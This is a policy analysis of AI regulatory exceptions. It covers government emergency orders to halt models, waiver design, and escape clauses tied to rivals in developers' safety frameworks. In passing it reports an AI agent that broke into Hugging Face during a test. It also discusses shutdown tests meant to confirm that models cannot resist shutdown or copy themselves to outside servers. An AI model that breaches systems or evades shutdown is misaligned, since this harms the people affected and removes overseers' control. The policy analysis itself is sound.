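Refinery exemptions multiplied even though they last one year, the same as most critical-use exemptions, so an expiry date alone does not explain the difference. A refinery can plead the same hardship every year, but a strawberry grower's case for using methyl bromide became weaker as alternatives improved and other growers switched to them. Applicants for methyl bromide exemptions also had to help improve those alternatives.

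The critical-use exemption also had a public total, measured in tonnes, so governments could compare each request with the previous year's and ask why it had not fallen. The EPA eventually published how many refinery exemptions it had granted, but there was no limit on how many it could grant. The Clean Air Act doesn't limit the number of plants a president can exempt either.

The outcome also depended on who had to agree. Exemptions for American strawberry growers needed the agreement of other countries, which had no reason to protect those growers, and experts outside the government checked the evidence. Biofuel producers could sue only after the EPA had decided, and their lawsuits caused delay and confusion more than they restrained the agency. For the Clean Air Act exemptions, one person judged whether both conditions were met and also announced the political goal that the exemptions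 served.

AI waivers granted because companies are not ready could follow the methyl bromide model. Suppose a regulator may excuse developers from a new testing duty because there are too few qualified evaluators. The law could allow waivers for at most sixteen models in the first year, eight in the second, four in the third and none after that. Each applicant would have to show that it had tried to book an evaluator and was paying to train more. Emergency waivers need a separate clause without a declining cap, since a cyberattack in the fourth year may justify a waiver as much as one in the first. The separate clause should also prevent a company from describing its lack of preparation as a crisis once the ordinary waivers run out.

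## Emergency orders to stop a model

An emergency order requires a company to take drastic action at once, usually by switching off or restricting a model that people already use, whereas a waiver lets a company do less than the law requires. On 18 November 2026, California's government and a committee of British MPs each proposed a power to issue such orders, and three members of Congress published an outline of another the next day. None of these proposals is law, but the European Commission already has a slower version of the power under the AI Act.

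### California's proposal

The California report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends legislation but is not itself binding. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters reported that the report followed cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

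In *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describes how the power would work. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault must contain it immediately. State officials can issue a binding order only if the danger is grave, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the developer cannot or will not act. The order stays in force while the courts hear any challenge. Officials should order a complete shutdown only as a last resort.

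Giving the developer the first chance to contain a fault makes sense, since it usually knows the most about the fault and can act fastest. This also makes a false emergency harder to claim, because a developer that has already cut off a faulty model can show that no order is necessary. But officials would decide whether the developer had done enough, and a hostile official could reject every remedy as inadequate. The statute should therefore define containment and give the developer a fixed number of hours to achieve it.

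Officials also need to hear about the danger in time to act. The report proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or to 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent.

Developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers. These would cover stopping a training run, disabling autonomous agents and restricting who can use a model. Independent bodies would test the procedures regularly and check that an advanced model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

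The tests should include partial shutdowns, because a government can choose the least restrictive measure only if the developer is technically able to carry it out. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had to switch both models off for everyone.

The report concedes that a model already running on servers the developer doesn't control is hard to disable. The order is therefore most useful while the developer still controls every copy, which gives officials a reason to act early, on weaker evidence.

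### What would set off an order

California's proposal requires officials to judge how grave the danger is, but outsiders can largely observe whether the developer has acted. Most of the other texts depend on judgement alone.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the government could stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after the bill became law, while most of its other measures would start 18 months later. The Secretary would therefore have to judge what counts as a serious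 danger for a year and a half without most of the bill's safety regime.

The FRONTIER Act has a more detailed emergency clause. Representative Lori Trahan, who led the original bill with Jay Obernolte, has since revised it without him. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the July version. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time for this. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding.

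Each order has to state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for ending it. The Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. After that, the developer can go to a federal court in Washington. Congress receives every order, along with a report twice a year. Defying an order can cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

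The definition of the trigger is the weak point. The summary defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so a model that could help someone build a weapon at some unknown date arguably presents such a risk every day. Requiring the *harm* to be imminent, perhaps within 30 days, would limit the Secretary's discretion more.

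The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran in July, would be triggered by specified incidents, which are easier to observe. Companies would report these incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

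An observable trigger can miss the event that lawmakers had in mind. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so it might not have counted. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A newly launched system cannot meet that threshold unless the law treats it as a version of an older one.

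Anthropic's draft bill, which the company has shared privately with members of Congress, has the narrowest trigger. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable risk of soon killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The casualty and damage thresholds are less objective than they look because they apply to predicted harm, which can't be measured. Baker Botts adds that no incident reported by the leading laboratories has reached either threshold.

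Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended a new regulator in its report *Guardrails for Growth*. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend services whose risks cannot be controlled. The committee heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. It therefore wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute to supply technical evidence, and the regulator to enforce the result. If ministers set these limits in advance, the regulator will have less freedom to invent a standard for a particular company.

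Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that ignore such a request up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Withdrawing a model is far more drastic, but the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate".

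A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can shorten this period in an emergency. Suing the Commission does not suspend its decisions unless the EU courts order it. It is therefore ordinary practice in Europe for orders to take effect immediately, pending review, though this is perhaps the most contentious part of California's plan.

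| Text | Who can stop a model | What sets off the power | Fact or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California report (recommendation) | State officials | Grave danger, and the developer fails to act | Judgement, then largely fact |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Secretary of Commerce | "Serious and immediate danger" | Judgement |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Judgement |
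| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Department of Homeland Security | Reported incident of a specified kind | Fact, then discretion |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk above a numerical level of harm | Judgement |
| UK committee report (recommendation) | New regulator | Risks that cannot be controlled | Judgement |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Judgement |

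If officials could order a model stopped only after a specified event, they would have to wait for an incident, so it is hard to avoid relying on their judgement as well. A law could let them issue an order at once after an observable event, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, but require the agreement of somebody outside the agency for an order based on a forecast.

### Limits on automated research

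California's report also recommends letting the state cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could restrict this work if it threatened to cause a catastrophe.

The SAFE AI Act would give a similar power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could require companies to specify and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

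Dario Amodei proposed a simpler restriction on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced successors. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

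These limits differ in how easily an inspector could check them. A ninety-day period is easy to check, although a company might claim that its newest model is only an update of the last one. Computing power is measurable too, if the inspector can tell which jobs belong to automated research. A limit on the growth of capabilities would depend on an index, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether growth had doubled.

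A growth limit would also protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect. A developer that is behind can catch up only by improving faster than the leader, and the limit would forbid that. Officials who wanted to help the leader could therefore do so with a rule that applied equally to everyone.

Unlike an order to stop one model immediately, a cap of this kind might bind the whole industry for years, and the regulator has time to publish a proposal and take comments before imposing it. Lawmakers should keep the emergency procedure for cases in which a particular project is about to cause harm, even if they grant both powers in the same law.

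### False emergencies and slow courts

A government with a shutdown power could use it against a company it dislikes. The company would start losing customers immediately and might never get them back, even if it later won in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final one would last four and a half months, about as long as DeepSeek thought V4-Pro was behind the best closed models. Officials might not need to issue an order, because threatening one would give them the same leverage over a company as the power to grant it a waiver.

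A recent US case shows the danger. In early 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation. But an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

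The export controls on Anthropic's models came three months later and lasted only 18 days. There may have been a good reason for them. But an ordinary lawsuit takes far longer than 18 days to reach a judgment, so a short order can do damage before any court has ruled on the reason for it.

Supporters of immediate effect reply that courts would be too slow to stop a real emergency. An agent breaking into hospital networks will continue while a court prepares for a hearing, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. If an order took effect only after the last appeal, a developer could keep a dangerous model running for months by suing.

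But the reply is weaker against a requirement to go to a judge first, like the one in Anthropic's draft. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order on the day they receive the request, without hearing the other side, if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. A judge can act fast enough for many emergencies if the law allows an order on this kind of preliminary evidence. The harder problem is that a judge may not be able to assess a technical claim in an afternoon, especially if some of the evidence is classified.

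Under American surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorize emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance has to stop. An AI law could adopt a similar compromise by letting an official halt a model immediately and making the order lapse after seven days unless a judge confirmed it. The government would have to start the court case and prove its claim while the model stayed off. A false emergency could still take a model offline for a week, rather than four months.

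The federal government also already has some informal power over models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the federal framework for vetting models was still unpublished, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize what the administration already does. A company that objects to an informal practice has no statutory deadline or hearing to rely on. A written emergency power with strict limits could be an improvement, but only if officials cannot bypass it.

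To prevent this, the July version of the FRONTIER Act makes its clause the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft similarly bars every agency but the Commerce Department from suspending a model. An official could get around the FRONTIER Act's wording by giving another reason. The June controls, for example, restricted access by foreign nationals, and a future government could impose the same controls without mentioning catastrophic risk.

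### The National Emergencies Act

Congress has tried before to stop presidents from abusing emergency powers. In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933, and that some 470 statutes gave the president extra powers during an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which requires the president to declare an emergency formally and name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, and each house of Congress must meet every six months to consider ending it.

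About fifty US national emergencies were in force in early 2026. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Iran, and every president since has renewed it. Most of these emergencies support sanctions against foreign governments, criminals or armed groups, and Congress has often wanted the sanctions too, so the number doesn't prove abuse. But it does show that an annual expiry date achieves little when the person who declared the emergency can renew it by publishing a notice.

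The Act originally let a majority in both houses of Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change anyone's legal rights without presenting the measure to the president. Two years later, Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency against the president's wishes.

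In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump was using to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override him. In 2023 Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency, but President Biden signed that resolution.

Even holding a vote can be difficult. The Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report on a resolution, so that party leaders cannot prevent a vote on it. In 2025 the House of Representatives decided that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against certain tariff emergencies, so the deadline never arrived. An AI law that relies on a compulsory vote should therefore end an emergency order automatically if the vote does not take place.

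The tariffs show that courts can strike down an emergency measure but may not stop it quickly. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and from February 2025 he imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports to deal with an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. A trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting them during the litigation. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the 1977 law does not authorize tariffs.

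By then the government had collected well over $100 billion. Importers could seek refunds, but a company whose model had been offline for a year could not recover the lost time. This supports the critics of immediate effect. But the delay resulted largely from the decision to leave the tariffs in place during the appeals, and courts can move faster. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, a district court ruled against him within three weeks and the Supreme Court within two months.

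The Court in *Learning Resources* decided what the word "regulate" covers but not whether trade deficits were a real emergency. Judges seldom second-guess a president on such a question, and they would probably be just as reluctant to say that a model was not dangerous. Judges could review an order more easily if the AI law listed the measures an order may contain and required specific evidence, such as a test result that an independent evaluator has reproduced. A judge can check whether that evidence exists without deciding what counts as an emergency.

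The tariff case also shows why it matters to restrict the other laws a government could use instead. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a new tariff under a different, stricter law, which caps the rate at 15 percent and the duration at 150 days unless Congress extends it. The ruling did limit him, but he still had a tariff. A government that lost a case over an AI emergency order could similarly turn to export controls or procurement rules.

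### A rising majority

*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the Yale constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman, proposes a way to limit how long emergency detention powers last after a terrorist attack. The executive could act alone for only a week or two, until the legislature had time to vote. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent of the votes, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A majority of the National Assembly can approve the first extension of a state of emergency, but later ones need 60 percent.

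Ackerman's proposal would let a minority in Congress end an emergency. If both houses had to approve each extension, 88 representatives or 21 senators could end one once extensions required 80 percent approval. Under the current National Emergencies Act, ending an emergency over a president's veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, if everyone votes. A president who used an emergency against opponents would lose it within months under the proposal, because those opponents could vote against extending it.

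A small minority could also end a state of emergency while the danger remained, and might demand something in return for extending it. Ackerman accepts this risk because an emergency that lasts many months has usually become a lasting problem, which the legislature should handle through ordinary law. This argument is partly convincing for AI. A model that can design a pathogen in March can still do so in September, so an order stopping it might lapse only because the majority needed to extend it had risen over time. But six months is long enough for a regulator to hold a normal proceeding, hear the developer and impose a lasting restriction.

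Congress is also poorly suited to voting on individual models. Its members would have to study a technical file every two months, and a company with enough money could lobby the 21 senators it needed. An independent panel could vote instead. If the panel had nine members, the first extension might need five votes, the second six and the third seven. No member should work for a developer or owe their appointment to the official who issued the order.

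The regulator should have to begin ordinary proceedings when it asks for the first extension. If the emergency order expired before proceedings began, the developer could switch the model back on, and the regulator could not issue a second order on the same evidence.

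## Escape clauses in companies' own safety frameworks

Until a government issues an emergency order, the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to train or release. The largest developers have published safety frameworks that describe how they will decide, and several of these frameworks allow exceptions. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the company chooses most of the content. A company that promises to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready breaks the law if it releases the model without them, unless its framework allows the release because a rival has already launched something similar.

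### The duty to explain a change

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute also requires the framework to describe any criteria that trigger an update, so companies can write their own adaptation triggers.

No official has to approve the modification, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A developer could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The duty also covers only changes to the framework, so a company that uses an exception already in the text has nothing to justify under this provision. Its report on the new model must summarize its risk assessments, from which an attentive reader might infer that it had used the exception. To close the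 gap, legislators could treat each use of an exception as a material modification and require the justification before the weaker safeguard takes effect. Illinois's annual audits, once they begin, may also uncover exceptions that companies used without announcing it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the regulator more information. Providers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must send the AI Office their unredacted framework, and every update, within five business days of confirming it. Each update needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. These signatories also reassess the framework every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate or that they aren't following it. The public learns more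 under California's rule, however, because Europeans may see only a summary.

The code also allows a signatory to go ahead with a model only if the signatory finds the systemic risks acceptable. A company that lowered its safeguards because a rival had none would have to argue that its own model's risks were still acceptable. Nobody outside the AI Office knows how the office would treat that argument. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act's duties still bind it.

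### One framework for the law, another for the company

The best-known exceptions are in the companies' older policies, not in the documents that California enforces. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its framework under California's law and its public summary under the EU code. Its older Preparedness Framework still describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. SB 53 therefore apparently did not require Anthropic to justify rewriting its voluntary policy in February 2026, though the company published a justification.

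There is a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the framework the law requires. A company that could be fined for missing any target in its framework would set easier targets, while a voluntary policy lets it aim higher. But outsiders tend to judge a company by its voluntary promises, which the state can't enforce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic makes one submission for the law and a different one "for real". SB 53 narrows this gap slightly by banning materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that lied about following its voluntary policy could therefore be liable, but not one that openly changed the policy.

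The legal frameworks also leave room for judgement. Under its governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that reduce them sufficiently. It decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An Attorney General would find it hard to prove that such a judgement violated the framework. But OpenAI must also document why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. If it published those conditions, outsiders could check whether any of them had occurred.

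### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), OpenAI "may" adjust its own requirements. According to All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, the company would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't substantially raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to make the adjustment, on the advice of an internal safety group.

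These conditions are fairly good, because outsiders can at least partly observe the event, and the announcement would let them dispute it. But the clause is closer to a permanent loosening than to a usual escape clause, because it has no expiry date and OpenAI doesn't have to restore its old requirements if the rival later improves its safeguards or withdraws its model.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) commits the company to delay a "highly capable" model only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or would meet the policy's threshold for a doubled rate of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument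 that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it can't confirm what a rival has done, but Anthropic has no commitment to delay if it can't tell whether a rival is close behind. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. The condition about competitors' safety is also hard to meet because it covers all of them. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety case, the chance that all five could make one would be only 33 percent.

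Some of Anthropic's plans are unconditional, such as maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. If it goes ahead with a model largely because other companies' models create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the risk report. Normally, the chief executive and one other official can approve it. The report must also explain how the comparison with other companies influenced the decision and what Anthropic did to encourage regulation.

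Google DeepMind included a much vaguer reservation in its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, defined a model's danger by whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If another company's model can already enable the same attack, a new Meta model doesn't meet that definition, so Meta needs no exception to release it.

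| Clause | What sets it off | Who decides | How outsiders learn of it | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, adjusted requirements | Rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Company leadership | Public announcement | None specified |
| Anthropic, no commitment to delay | No clear evidence of a lead, and no strong evidence that all rivals are safe | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk report, every 3 to 6 months or with a much more capable release | Commitment applies again if the evidence appears |
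| Anthropic, comparison with rivals' risk | Comparison plays a major role in going ahead | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve | Risk report, possibly redacted | Reviewed in later reports |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar safeguards | Internal safety councils | No procedure specified | None specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Harm is already possible without Meta's model | Senior managers | No procedure specified | None once the model is free to download |

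### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was much stricter. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required higher levels for more dangerous models. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

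Some of the company's later revisions loosened the policy. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log that it once completed a round of evaluations three days late, and that it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security level had to withstand, and eight days later it put that level into effect. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and some were sensible, since rushing evaluations often makes them worse. But when a company edits a requirement shortly before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing a mistake or making the requirement easier to meet.

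On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect two weeks later without the promise to pause. Under this version, Anthropic can keep developing a dangerous model if it lacks clear evidence that it has a lead, even if no competitor has released a comparable model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* described a stricter condition, reporting that Anthropic would no longer stop if a competitor had already released a comparable or better model.

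Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. An executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", and it was preparing for a future in which keeping the promise would do harm.

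GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason, which is better than the first. Anthropic itself measured whether it had crossed a threshold, and crossing one could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. It therefore had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one, and failing to declare it would have misled the public about the risk.

Removing the consequence only partly solves this problem. Anthropic still decides whether a model is "highly capable", and deciding that it is can lead to a delay or an outside review. In July the company ruled out one reading of the threshold, under which AI tools could have triggered it just by offsetting a slowdown from other causes, with no faster progress overall. It disclosed the change and gave a plausible reason. By autumn it was telling investors that it might soon meet the revised threshold, so the revision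 had not put it out of reach. An independent evaluator could have made both decisions without the conflict of interest, and Anthropic could then have kept a strict consequence.

Critics worried more about trust than incentives. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) credits Anthropic with announcing in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises. He still thinks it broke commitments that people had relied on, and that this will make future agreements harder, both between laboratories and with governments. Defenders point out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Critics answer that the promise read as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had wanted a conditional promise, it could have written one from the start.

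The critics have the stronger argument. People who joined or supported Anthropic because of the promise had little reason to give much weight to a warning about circumstances that, by the company's own account, still hadn't occurred when it dropped the promise. The warning did have some value, because careful readers could infer from it what kind of excuse to expect.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies couldn't abandon safety practices "quietly". Anthropic later abandoned its promise despite the publicity, and a law that requires only disclosure would have produced much the same result.

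### A delay that no clause required

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described the delays as "costly".

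The delay is evidence against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, and its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading can't show what the delay will cost, but investors didn't treat it as a disaster.

The delay is weaker evidence that companies will keep promises to pause. No clause in Anthropic's policy required it. Amodei presented it as a choice, and the company itself will judge in January whether it has done enough. A six-week delay is also easier for a company that expects to stay near the front than for one that has fallen behind, and nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if it fell behind. Its motives may also have been mixed. Days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not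 a safe laboratory, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the debut.

Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period for new models on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every developer. The 14 days are a rough measure of how much restraint the company will accept alone. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). If that framework stated what would start and end a delay, outsiders could hold Anthropic to its next delay.

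### Is restraint futile if rivals go ahead?

The argument that safeguards are futile once a rival has released a dangerous model depends on whether the rival's model creates the same danger or an additional one. Suppose a competitor publishes a model that anyone can download and use to get instructions for making a pathogen. A second company that blocks the same instructions now prevents little harm, because a terrorist can use the first model instead.

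Loss of control is different because each powerful model that might escape or sabotage its company's work adds another chance of catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose each model without adequate safeguards has an independent 10 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The first adds 10 percentage points to the total risk, the second 9, the third 8.1, the fourth 7.3 and the fifth 6.6. Each company after the first can truthfully say that it adds less risk than the one before, yet together the five raise the risk to 41 percent. The same pattern holds whenever the risks are independent. An exception for rivals' behaviour is therefore much easier to defend for misuse of a capability that is already freely available than for loss of control.

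Anthropic would reply that a company at the front affects more than its own share of the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. He considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. These are serious reasons not to stop for years, but they are weak reasons against a delay of a few weeks, as Anthropic's own decision suggests. Every company near the front can also use them to justify staying there.

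The clauses can also trigger one another. Suppose a new developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. OpenAI confirms this and lowers its requirements to slightly above the newcomer's. Anthropic can no longer find strong evidence that all its competitors are safe, so its commitment to match them lapses. Google DeepMind can point to three developers without the protections it recommended, and under Meta's 2025 definition, a similar model no longer uniquely enables anything. Every company has followed its own framework, and the newcomer can cite the industry's lower standards if asked to improve its own.

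OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this process, because it keeps the company from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level. Its promise not to raise the overall risk substantially is less reliable, because small increases can add up to a large one if each developer measures from the level of risk that the previous departure created.

Such a chain can start even without a careless newcomer. Developers keep their unreleased models secret, so each may suspect that a rival is about to overtake it. If they all made commitments like Anthropic's, that suspicion alone would be enough for them to suspend those commitments, as in Obstfeld's model of devaluation. Restoring the safeguards would be harder, because each company would wait for evidence that the others had already restored theirs.

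Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A regulator can stop one company's departure from justifying the next by deciding the factual question once for everyone. A law like SB 53 could forbid exceptions based on competitors' behaviour in developers' binding frameworks, and let developers ask the regulator to confirm that a rival's release had made a particular safeguard pointless. If it had, the regulator would suspend that safeguard for all developers for a fixed period. Otherwise, the rival would have to meet the existing standard, so other developers would have no departure to cite.

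## Who may invoke an exception, and what it costs them

A regulator that can suspend a safeguard for every developer has more power than any single company, and the government behind it may have its own reasons to use that power. Lawmakers can require several people to agree before an exception starts, or they can ensure that whoever grants it loses something by doing so. American banking law relies mainly on the first approach, and trade law mainly on the second.

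### Three approvals for a bank rescue

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which takes over failed American banks, insures each depositor up to $250,000. Since 1991 Congress has required it to handle each failure in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so it may not protect deposits above that limit if doing so would add to the fund's losses.

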